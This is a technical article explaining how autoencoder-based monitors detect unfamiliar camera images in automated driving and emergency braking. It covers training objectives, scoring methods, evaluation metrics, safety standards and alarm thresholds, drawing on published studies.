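# Detecting unfamiliar camera images in automated driving and emergency braking with autoencoder reconstruction error

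## What the monitor does and which driving components it watches

Out-of-distribution detection in automated driving means recognising, while the car is moving, camera images unlike those used to train the car's neural networks. One method uses an autoencoder, an additional neural network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Because it is trained only on images of ordinary driving, it tends to rebuild ordinary images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between an image and its rebuilt copy, called the reconstruction error, can therefore set off an alarm. The autoencoder and its alarm rule form the *monitor*, and the network whose input images the monitor checks is the *monitored component*.

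Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a failure that such a monitor should catch. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 m ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to brake, aiming to stop 1 to 3 m short of the other car. The network was trained on images with precipitation settings from 0 to 20 out of 100, and in those conditions its average error was about half a metre. In one run, the precipitation setting rose above 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the one in front. Slippery roads did not contribute to the crash, because rain in this simulator changes only the image and not the car's physical behaviour. Throughout the run, the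 network kept producing distance estimates without any measure of their reliability.

### The monitored components

The distance estimator in this example serves automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision threatens. AEB can also use a pedestrian recogniser, which detects whether a person is in the car's path, as in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Other networks steer directly from images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) studies steering networks trained on recordings that pair each camera image with the human driver's steering angle. Cai and Koutsoukos also monitored CARLA's own driving network, which was trained on 14 hours of human driving and controls the accelerator and brake as well as the steering.

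Errors are much easier to identify in some of these components than in others. A distance estimate can be checked against the true distance in a simulator, and a recogniser is wrong if it misses a pedestrian who is there. But there is usually no agreed correct steering angle. Stocco and colleagues point out that a network entering a 90-degree bend might reasonably choose one angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph.

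### Unusual images, wrong outputs and crashes

An image is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training images, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. An OOD image may differ in how familiar things look, as with rain, darkness or a blurred lens (covariate shift), or in what the scene contains, such as a kind of object absent from the training data (semantic shift).

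The definition is exact, but nobody can write down the distribution of all driving images, so researchers choose where it ends. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the researchers brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4. None of these drops marks the point where the images became OOD. Cai and Koutsoukos put the boundary at a precipitation setting of 20 because their training data stopped there.

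Three other conditions are easy to confuse with an unusual image, though each can occur alone. The image may fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers specify that a driving function should work. The component may misinterpret the image, or the vehicle as a whole may fail.

During one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs in light rain, the reconstruction error rose when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct accurately. The rain stayed within the trained range, and the distance estimates were good enough for the car to stop 1.98 m behind the car ahead.

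An image outside the ODD may still be familiar to the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared 12,212 training images for runway detection in aircraft landing with a written ODD and found that only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside it. A network trained on the full set might easily find the runway in the other 4,344 because it has seen them in training. An image can also be unfamiliar despite being inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to a car's ODD but appears in very few training images. A Chinese sign, by contrast, is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market.

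Components also make mistakes on ordinary images. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified about 6% of the unaltered photographs. The distance estimator in the braking example had a mean error of 0.56 m on test images made under the same conditions as its training images. The controller is designed to leave at least a metre, so an error of that size need not cause a collision.

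Finally, a series of slightly inaccurate steering angles can take a car off a familiar road in fair weather, even though no single angle is identifiable as the mistake. Stocco and colleagues therefore define *misbehaviour* at the level of the whole system, as a violation of the vehicle's requirements caused by the network's output. Their experiments count collisions and departures from the road.

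Reconstruction error measures only how unusual an image is for the autoencoder. Guérin and colleagues argue that every safety monitor should instead be judged by how well it finds the component's errors. Even a monitor that perfectly identified out-of-distribution (OOD) images would reject images the component handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accept familiar-looking images the component gets wrong, which is dangerous. The images the component handles correctly form its *model scope*, the set of images x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the component's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, include OOD monitors in a chain, after a check on the operational design domain (ODD) and before a monitor that looks for errors in the component itself.

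The case for scoring monitors against actual errors is strong for a distance estimator or a pedestrian recogniser, because the correct answers are available in testing. This is harder to do for steering networks, because the correct output Ω(x) is generally unknown. The nearest substitute is to score the monitor against misbehaviour of the vehicle.

### Black-box and white-box monitors

A *white-box* monitor reads the internal activations or weights of the monitored component. A *black-box* monitor uses only the component's inputs or outputs. A separate autoencoder is a black-box monitor because it needs only the incoming image. Stocco and colleagues chose this approach because it works with any network architecture and requires no change to the driving network. They also regard two common measures of a network's confidence, its output probabilities and the entropy of those probabilities,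 as unreliable for networks as complex as those in cars. They class both as white-box measures, although a monitor could obtain them from the output alone. A carmaker that buys a camera unit from a supplier can add a black-box monitor without seeing the supplier's network or altering a component that has already passed its tests.

The monitor still needs suitable training images. Cai and Koutsoukos trained theirs on the same 8,160 images as the distance estimator. A supplier that keeps its network secret may well keep its training data secret too. If the carmaker then trains the monitor on its own images, the monitor will judge what is unusual relative to those images, which may not match what is unusual for the component.

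A monitor that checks only images has no information about how the component processes them. If engineers retrain the distance estimator to cope with heavy rain, the monitor will keep raising alarms in heavy rain until they retrain it too. Dario and colleagues see some merit in this separation, because an alarm from an input-only monitor at least concerns the image. A white-box monitor detects odd patterns inside the component, which could come from an odd image or from the component's misreading of a normal one, and it cannot distinguish between the two.

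### Where reconstruction error comes from

The method depends on a bottleneck. The code in the middle of an autoencoder holds far fewer numbers than the image, so it cannot preserve every detail, and training favours whatever recurs in the training images. For an image of width W and height H with C colour channels, Stocco and colleagues compute the error as the mean squared difference between the original x and the rebuilt image x′:

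e = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

where the sum runs over every pixel and channel. Training makes this number small for ordinary images. Nothing in it makes the number large for unusual ones; that part is an assumption, and the usefulness of the monitor rests on it.

Reconstruction error was applied to driving as early as the early 1990s. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added a second set of outputs to a small steering network, which was also trained to reproduce its input, a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. A person drove the test vehicle for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile of road, to collect several hundred training images. Pomerleau measured the correlation ρ between each new image and its reconstruction and used 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error. He preferred correlation to a pixel-by-pixel distance because it ignores changes in overall brightness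 and contrast, which can occur in familiar scenes.

On a quarter-mile stretch that widened from a one-lane path into a two-lane street, reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's steering error, measured against a person's steering at the same points. Pomerleau used the signal to slow the vehicle when reconstruction was poor. He also ran networks for different kinds of road in parallel and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. With this method, the Navlab test vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph.

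The figure of 0.92 comes from one short stretch of road and a network with very narrow training. Pomerleau credited the method's success to that narrow training and to the small number of internal units. His design was not a black-box monitor, because it reconstructed the image from the steering network's own internal units. He worried that reconstruction might crowd out features the network needed for steering, though he had seen no sign of it, and suggested giving reconstruction its own units. A fully separate autoencoder goes further and shares no units with the steering network.

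Later writers often trace the approach to An and Cho (2015), who describe it in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* as an existing technique, already used with autoencoders and with principal components analysis, an older statistical method of compression. They added a score for the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes data as a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. Their method draws several codes from that distribution, calculates how probable the original data would be given each one, and averages the results. They tested it on handwritten digits and records of network intrusions, so their results are not direct evidence about road scenes. Two groups, Stocco and colleagues and Cai and Koutsoukos, later applied their own autoencoders to simulated driving.

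### Counting the monitor's mistakes

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when none was due, and a *missed detection* is a failure to raise one that was due. Suppose four ordinary images have reconstruction errors of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.030, and three images on which an alarm is due have errors of 0.020, 0.035 and 0.050. With the threshold at 0.025, the monitor raises one false alarm in four (the image at 0.030) and misses one detection in three (the image at 0.020). Raising the threshold to 0.032 removes the false alarm but not the miss, and lowering it to 0.018 removes the miss but not the false alarm.

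AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that should trigger an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The example contains 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the image that should trigger an alarm scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Even when the AUROC is high, there may be no single threshold that gives an acceptable balance of errors.

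All these figures depend on which events should trigger an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulated drives past black lines painted on the road to mislead CARLA's driving network. Their monitor raised an alarm in every drive, but the car crashed in only 69. The monitor made no mistakes if the painted lines alone justify an alarm, but 36 of its alarms were false if only a crash does. The figures also depend on the unit counted, which in the rain experiment was a whole drive rather than a single image.

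### Safety standards

The car in the rain had no broken part, so ISO 21448 fits its case better than ISO 26262. ISO 26262 sets out how manufacturers should control hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, and the scope of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance. The 2018 edition is still the published one, but a draft replacement for Part 8 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that are badly specified or perform inadequately. It covers emergency braking as well as higher levels of automation. ISO began studying a working draft of its revision on 3 July 2026.

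In *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), ISO asks developers to address unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors of AI elements, and describes properties they can use to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The document is a publicly available specification, not a full International Standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full standard under the same number, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

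*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced AMLAS, a University of York method that York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers as guidance. It asks developers to build a safety case for each machine-learning component, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe in a stated context. AMLAS has six stages, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a traffic-sign detector. A monitor belongs mainly to the last stage, deployment. Hodge and colleagues write that developers must also specify at this stage how the system responds to the monitor's alerts.

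## Training the autoencoder and choosing what it scores

### Collecting and splitting the images

The training images define what is normal for the monitor, so building it starts with choosing which driving to include. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) made this choice by hand. They kept 94 of the 288 simulated driving videos in Synthia, selecting those that show daytime traffic in dry weather on straight roads, which gave them 27,519 training images. For a second monitor, they took 1,870 images from a small release of nuScenes, a set of real recordings from city streets that includes some night driving. Darkness could therefore serve as an unfamiliar condition for the Synthia monitor but not for the nuScenes one.

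These images need no labels, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. Engineers train it on most of the images and hold back the rest as a calibration set, which shows how large the reconstruction error gets on ordinary images that the autoencoder has not seen.

The obvious way to divide the images between training and calibration is to shuffle all the frames and draw at random. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, did this with a Ford data set recording of one real drive under cloudy skies. They put 3,556 frames into training and 889 into calibration. They shuffled the frames because the alarm rule they use assumes that the order of the images carries no information, and frames in their recorded order violate that assumption.

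However, shuffling splits neighbouring frames between the training and calibration sets. The Ford camera took seven frames a second, so these frames show nearly the same scene. With four-fifths of the frames in training, about 96% of the calibration images have at least one immediate neighbour there. The calibration errors then measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs further frames of a drive it was trained on. On a new road in the same weather, the errors will usually be larger, and an alarm threshold based on the calibration set will produce too many false alarms.

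Splitting the data by drive, so that all frames from a recording go in either the training set or the test set, gives a more realistic estimate but requires many drives. Feng and colleagues instead split each of the ten nuScenes videos, keeping the first 48 frames for testing and training on the rest. This removes most of the near-duplicates, but the test images still show the same streets as the training images.

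### The training objectives

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns an image x into a code z = E(x), and a decoder D, which turns the code into a rebuilt image x′ = D(z). Training adjusts the weights of both to make the average squared error over the n training images as small as possible:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/M) ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

Here M = WHC is the number of values in an image, and ‖·‖² sums the squared differences over all of them. For a single image, the loss equals the reconstruction error.

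In a VAE, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distribution. These numbers are the *latent variables*. Training maximises

L(θ, φ; x) = E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − D_KL(q_φ(z|x) ‖ p(z))

φ and θ are the weights of the encoder and the decoder. The encoder outputs the distribution q_φ(z|x) over codes z for image x, and E_q is the average over codes drawn from it. The decoder assigns the density p_θ(x|z) to the original image, given the code z. Engineers fix the prior p(z) in advance, usually as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every latent variable. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

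The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the image, and the second penalises codes that stray from the prior. Their difference is at most log p(x), the log-density that the whole model gives the image, so the objective is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO.

With normal distributions the divergence has a simple formula:

D_KL = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − ln σₖ² − 1)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.32. An encoder that returned μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image would incur no penalty, but it would give the decoder no information about the image, so training has to balance the two terms.

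The likelihood term looks quite different from a squared error, but under a common assumption they are the same thing. Suppose the decoder's density treats each value of the image as normally distributed around the rebuilt value x′ⱼ, with the same fixed variance s² everywhere. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p_θ(x|z) = (1/2s²) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² + (M/2) ln(2πs²)

The last term does not depend on the image, so it does not affect training. Feng and colleagues set s² = 1, which leaves M/2 times the mean squared error. Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising the squared error. The VAE then differs from a plain autoencoder in its random codes and its divergence penalty.

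It is easy to leave out the factor M/2 when programming the loss. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this factor is 75,264. Adding the *mean* squared error to the full divergence in effect multiplies the divergence by that number, and the resulting latent codes may hold almost no information about the image.

Cai and Koutsoukos used images of this size for emergency braking. Their encoder has four convolutional layers, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,568 units. It reduces the 150,528 values in each image to 1,024 latent variables, a factor of 147. The decoder mirrors the encoder. They trained the network for 250 passes through the data and then another 100 at a tenth of the learning rate.

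### Reconstruction error and reconstruction probability

Cai and Koutsoukos score an image by sampling several codes for it (ten in their illustrations) and calculating the squared error for each.

The reconstruction probability of An and Cho also uses several codes, but it accounts for how much each part of the data normally varies, so the decoder must return a variance as well as a mean for every value. If a reconstruction is off by 0.2 at one pixel among windblown leaves and at another on smooth asphalt, the squared error is 0.04 at both. But if the decoder returns a standard deviation of 0.2 for the leaf pixel and 0.02 for the asphalt pixel, the first is one standard deviation from the decoder's mean and the second is ten, so the asphalt pixel dominates the score. This advantage disappears if the variance is fixed, because for any given code the likelihood then ranks images exactly as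 the squared error does.

A high reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image, whereas a high reconstruction probability indicates a normal one, as *Squeezed Convolutional Variational AutoEncoder* (2017) explains. Despite its name, reconstruction probability is not the probability that the image is normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares out-of-distribution detectors for reinforcement learning, similarly advises against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

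### Why unfamiliar images should come out worse

The reason for the bottleneck is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder. If the code holds k numbers, every reconstructed image lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace of image space, and training fits that subspace as closely as possible to the training images. The error of a new image is its squared distance from the subspace, divided by M. A deep autoencoder has a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. An image with a shape or texture that the training images lack should lie off this surface, and because the decoder can only produce images on the surface, its output will differ from the input.

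This is only an assumption. A decoder that has learned to combine edges, shadows and patches of colour into cars may well be able to combine them into an object that was not in its training data. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs with low error. A later section covers cases in which a trained model assigns a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to its own training images.

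How well the monitor detects unfamiliar images depends on the size of the code. *Self-supervised quality evaluation of grid maps without ground truth* (2026) uses a VAE to find faults in maps that divide the surroundings into free and occupied cells, and notes that a large enough network, given enough time, would reduce its reconstruction loss to zero. If the code were as large as the image, the network could copy any input, familiar or not, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. A very small code loses detail in ordinary scenes too, so the error on an unusual object no longer stands out.

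Feng and colleagues searched for the best code size by experiment. For a monitor that scores images and corrects for each image's complexity, detection was best with four convolutional blocks and 1,024 latent variables, and got worse when they enlarged the code further. Such a search needs unfamiliar images to test on, so the choice of code size depends on which unfamiliar conditions the engineers thought of, even though the training does not.

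### Whole frames and crops

An average over the whole frame can hide a small object almost completely. Take a camera frame of 752 by 480 pixels, which has 360,960 pixels in all. An object of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1,600 of them, or 0.44%. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds the object very badly, with an error of 0.1, and the rest of the frame with its usual error of 0.004. The mean for the frame is

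0.9956 × 0.004 + 0.0044 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0044

The object's reconstruction error is 25 times the normal level, but the frame's score rises by only about 11%. If ordinary frames range from 0.003 to 0.006 depending on how many trees and shop signs they contain, no threshold can separate this frame from them.

Averaging the error over the image mainly makes new objects harder to detect. It has little effect on detecting rain, fog and darkness, which change most of the frame at once. Cropping helps in proportion to how much background it removes. In a 160 by 160 pixel crop around the same object, the object covers 6.25% of the area and the mean error is 0.010, two and a half times the usual value.

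One way to choose the crop is to use the recogniser's detections. The pedestrian-braking system SMIRK does this, scoring the part of the image where its recogniser has reported a pedestrian. This monitor can flag a suspect detection, but it has nothing to score if the recogniser misses a person. Another option is to cut the whole frame into tiles and use the largest tile error. That needs no detection, but a frame of this size holds about 14 such tiles, and each one is another chance for a false alarm in an ordinary scene.

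### Weighting pixels by their influence on the output

A crop keeps or discards each pixel outright. Cai and Koutsoukos weight the pixels instead, using a *saliency map*, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output of the monitored component. Their score is

α = (1/WHC) Σ s (x − x′)²

where s is the saliency of each pixel, scaled so that the total is the same for every image. In the dilution example, suppose the object receives half of the total weight. The weighted mean error is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.052, which is 13 times the usual value.

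They computed the maps with two methods, I-GOS and VisualBackProp. I-GOS hides parts of the image with a mask and searches for the mask that changes the component's output most. VisualBackProp combines the activations of the component's convolutional layers and projects them back onto the image.

The comparison used 200 simulated runs of the braking example. The rain stayed within the trained range in 108 runs and went beyond it in the other 92, which should have triggered an alarm. Across six settings of the alarm rule, the VAE without saliency raised four false alarms in total and the version with I-GOS raised three. Neither missed any of the 92 runs. The average delay was 17.6 to 19.8 frames without saliency and 21.1 to 24.0 frames with I-GOS. At 20 frames a second, the difference is about a fifth of a second, in which a car at 95 km/h travels more than 5 m. With other settings, tuned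 to give no false alarms, the version with I-GOS missed three runs over three trials of the 92, and the version without saliency missed two.

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the distance estimates are still good just beyond the trained range, so a slightly later alarm matches the component's actual error better. Weighting also reduced the reaction to the harmless speed-limit sign that their autoencoder could not reconstruct. These arguments are reasonable, but the counts of false alarms and missed detections did not clearly improve.

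Using saliency also makes the monitor depend on the component it monitors. Both methods need access to the component's internals, so the monitor is no longer black-box, and the saliency map comes from the same network whose output is in doubt. If a distance estimator doesn't respond to an overturned lorry because its training data contained none, the lorry's saliency will be close to zero and its large reconstruction error will barely affect the monitor's score.

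### Motion instead of appearance

Feng and colleagues gave their autoencoder optical flow instead of camera images. Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture has moved between one frame and the next. They argue that an unexpected movement near the car is dangerous, whereas a new background, such as countryside after town, poses no danger in itself.

Seven consecutive frames yield six flow fields. One encoder compresses the horizontal movements into 12 latent variables, another does the same for the vertical movements, and a single decoder rebuilds the flow from both codes. Training minimises the squared error plus the two divergences. The score is the sum of the two divergences alone, so the decoder, which shapes the codes during training, is not needed afterwards.

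They compared this design with an image VAE modelled on Cai and Koutsoukos's work, which scores reconstruction error, and with a β-VAE, a variant that scores the code of single images. All three used nearly the same convolutional layers. The detectors were supposed to raise alarms on four groups of test material: simulated unusual movements, rain simulated by Synthia, and rain drawn onto ordinary images from Synthia and from nuScenes. The table gives each detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, with every threshold set to catch 95% of the cases that called for an alarm.

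| Test material | Image VAE | β-VAE | Optical-flow VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual movement, Synthia | 0.397 | 0.413 | 0.483 |
| Simulated rain, Synthia | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| Added rain, Synthia | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.969 |
| Added rain, nuScenes | 0.653 | 0.504 | 0.713 |

The nuScenes test contained 480 ordinary and 480 rainy images, so a monitor that raised the alarm on every image would score 0.50. The β-VAE scored barely higher. Optical flow improved rain detection greatly in Synthia but only modestly on the real streets of nuScenes, although the image VAE had the higher AUROC there, 0.871 against 0.834. Feng and colleagues suspect that white streaks stand out more against the darker nuScenes images.

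In tests on unusual movement, which the flow monitor was designed to detect, more than half of its alarms were false. Two changes to training raised precision to 0.826. First, the prior's variance was estimated from the training data, because real flow values are spread far more narrowly than a standard normal distribution. Second, the Wasserstein distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, replaced the KL divergence, which makes training unstable when the variance is so small. Precision also depended on the number of frames. For a model trained on nuScenes and tested on Synthia, precision on unusual movement was 0.792 with six flow fields and 0.372 with one.

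Flow models had the clearest advantage when the training and test images came from different data sets. Those trained on nuScenes lost at most 0.026 in AUROC when tested on Synthia, and those trained on Synthia lost 0.053 to 0.064 on nuScenes. For the image VAE and the β-VAE, six of eight such tests gave an AUROC of about 0.5 or less. An AUROC below 0.5 means that ordinary images from the new data set tend to score higher than the rainy or dangerous ones.

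How much this counts against image scores depends on what the alarm is for. The monitored component in most cars reads images, and a new city may well disrupt it, so an alarm on arrival could be justified. A flow monitor is designed to ignore such a change. It also needs something to track. Feng and colleagues concede that it cannot work when visibility is close to zero, and they propose using a corrected image score alongside it for those conditions. The definition of "unusual" was also broad. In Synthia, the car turning at a junction was one of the movements that called for an alarm, because the training videos contained only straight roads.

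### Novelty in what the image means

Two images can be almost identical but call for opposite actions. For example, a zebra crossing with someone stepping onto it differs from an empty one in only a small number of pixels. Reconstruction error measures differences between pixels, so it may be low even when a scene is new in a way that should change what the car does.

Engineers working on monitors for automated vehicles examined this weakness in 2021 using 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. An ordinary autoencoder trained on digits easily identified letters as novel. The engineers then trained it on seven of the ten digits and tested it on the other three, which are made of the same kinds of strokes. It classified 84% of the images of those three digits as familiar.

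Their first remedy was a much smaller code, with its size based on the number of classes the monitored classifier distinguishes. For seven classes, the code should have between three and seven numbers. The minimum is three because three bits are enough to tell seven things apart. The layers should also shrink quickly, in the best version from 784 values to 512, 128 and then 7. This cut the share of missed digits to 4%.

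The second remedy changed the score. The monitor passes both the original and the rebuilt image to the classifier and compares the two outputs, so a difference between the images counts only if it alters the classification. The monitor missed no unfamiliar digits in this test, but it raised more false alarms. The method still qualifies as a black-box monitor, but the classifier has to run twice for each image. It also raises no alarm when the classifier gives the same wrong answer for both versions.

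Unlike an image of a digit on a plain background, a street scene contains many objects at once, and a steering network has no list of classes from which to derive the code size. Comparing outputs carries over more easily, since one could compare two steering angles or two distances, but the digit experiment does not show how well that would work on the road.

### Scores from the latent code

A VAE's encoder produces a distribution for each image, and that distribution's divergence from the prior can serve as a score without reconstructing the image. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that using the encoder alone is simpler and more efficient than using reconstruction error. In *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues applied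 this approach to a steering network in the CARLA simulator. They wanted the monitor to detect unusual images and report what was unusual about them, such as rain or brightness.

They used a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence in the training objective by a number β:

L = E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − β D_KL(q_φ(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Setting β above 1 penalizes information in the code more heavily, in the hope that the network will store each independent feature of the scene in its own latent variable, a property called *disentanglement*. If β is too high, the code becomes uninformative.

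The full method appeared in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). The engineers trained the autoencoder on eight simulated scenes of 750 images each, with rain and brightness both between 0 and 50%. To choose β and the number of latent variables, they first calculated the *mutual information gap* for each candidate network. This is the difference between how much information the most informative and second most informative latent variables give about a feature, divided by the feature's entropy. After a guided search of about 14 hours, they chose 30 latent variables and β = 1.4.

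The engineers next looked for the latent variables that respond to rain. They took three scenes that differed mainly in rain level (5, 40 and 50%). For each latent variable, they calculated the divergence from the prior in every image, then averaged the change from one image to the next over each scene. They looked for the variables whose averages differed most between the three scenes, then repeated the procedure with three scenes of different brightness. Variable 2 showed the largest difference for rain and variable 25 for brightness, and the engineers used these two to indicate the cause. For the general alarm, they used the mean divergence of five variables as the score.

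In the tests, a jump in rain to 60% raised the general score and the rain indicator, while the brightness indicator stayed below its threshold. A jump in brightness had the opposite effect on the two indicators. On a road missing from the training data, the general score rose at once but neither indicator crossed its threshold, which correctly suggested a cause other than rain or brightness.

The separation of features was much weaker than these runs suggest. The chosen network had a mutual information gap of 0.0018, where 1 would mean that a single latent variable held all the information about each feature. Variable 25, the brightness indicator, also ranked second for rain. The method worked in CARLA partly because the simulator varies rain and brightness independently. Real data may need several variables for each feature, according to the article.

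Choosing a few latent variables was not an improvement in every respect either. The best detector, with five variables, had an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of due alarms that the monitor raises. The fairest comparison is between two versions with 30 latent variables and β = 1, one using five of them and the other all 30. Using only five raised F1 from 86% to 96%, but the lowest sensitivity to either rain or brightness fell from 73% to 63%. The sensitivity figures need some caution because the article prints the usual formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round, though this does not affect F1.

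Without a decoder, the monitor needs less memory than a VAE that scores reconstruction error (2.49 GB against 3.6 GB). But it was slower in this test, taking 74 milliseconds per image on one processor core against 53 for the reconstruction VAE. With all 30 latent variables it took around 400 milliseconds, and evidently spent much of that time on the calculations after the encoder. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues on a workstation, the β-VAE took 7.2 milliseconds and the image VAE 12.7, which is closer to the speedup expected from leaving out half the network.

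Real images were harder to work with. The 2022 article used a small part of nuImages, a set of labelled street photographs, and trained on scenes with both traffic and pedestrians. Images that lacked either counted as out-of-distribution. The monitor recognised 65 of 70 such images and accepted all 30 ordinary ones. A hundred images from two short sequences provide only limited evidence, and a street without pedestrians poses little danger. The labels did not record continuous features such as the amount of rain, and the engineers struggled to find similar scenes in which only one feature changed. The procedure for choosing latent variables cannot be carried out properly without such scenes.

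A latent score also assumes that the encoder will place unfamiliar images farther from the prior. Informative latent variables differ from the prior on ordinary images too, so the score has to be compared with its normal range rather than with zero. An image with little structure might even land closer to the prior than usual, and an alarm triggered only by high scores would miss it. A similar effect may explain why the β-VAE of Feng and colleagues had an AUROC below 0.5 for rain added to Synthia images. They also observed that a latent variable could be among the most informative on one data set but not when they trained the same design on another.

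### Codes from other networks

Recent papers describe other ways to produce the code. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes the vector-quantised VAE, which replaces the normal distributions with discrete entries from a learned codebook. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses large, pretrained vision models instead of a specially trained encoder. It fits a density to their encodings of the training images and treats a low density as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. These encodings were clearly better at detecting shifts in driving images than the alternatives in the benchmark. The monitor then compares images using features learned from a far larger and more varied collection of pictures than any carmaker's own recordings, but the density still defines what is normal for the car.

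*AD4AD* (2026) tests eight visual anomaly detection methods on AnoVox, a data set made for finding anomalies on the road. Visual anomaly detection is already well established in factory inspection and medical imaging.

Even a better measure of novelty may not predict driving errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how well monitors predict when a driving network's planned path will differ from the human driver's. The novelty of the camera image barely predicted this, but a monitor trained with labelled examples on the planner's internal representation predicted it strongly. That result depended on how failure was defined. For sideways errors of more than a metre after three seconds, a baseline that used no latent representation did better. For heading errors of more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, gave an AUROC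 of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in bends.

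## Setting the threshold and combining frames into an alarm

Engineers have to decide how high any monitor's score may rise before the car reacts, and how to handle consecutive scores. The second decision arises because a camera takes ten or twenty images a second, and neighbouring images look nearly alike.

### A threshold for a single frame

Stocco and colleagues set the threshold of their monitor, SelfOracle, by fitting a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors of nominal driving and cutting off its upper tail. They chose the Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right. Its density for an error e is

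f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

where α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation √α/β. Maximum likelihood selects the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. A numerical search finds α, and β is then α divided by the mean error. (The article prints the reciprocal, which is a scale and not a rate.)

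For a VAE on one of the driving data sets, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or 0.038, with a standard deviation of 0.010. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames sets the threshold at about 0.056, the value above which 5% of the distribution lies. For 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution by assuming that the error at each pixel is normally distributed, which makes the sum of squared errors approximately Gamma. But a shape parameter of 15 corresponds to thirty independent errors of equal size, and a camera image contains tens of thousands of values. The pixel errors must therefore be correlated, presumably because some scenes are harder to reconstruct throughout. The Gamma curve is better regarded as a convenient description of the histogram, and a good fit in the middle is little evidence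 of a good fit in the tail, where the threshold lies.

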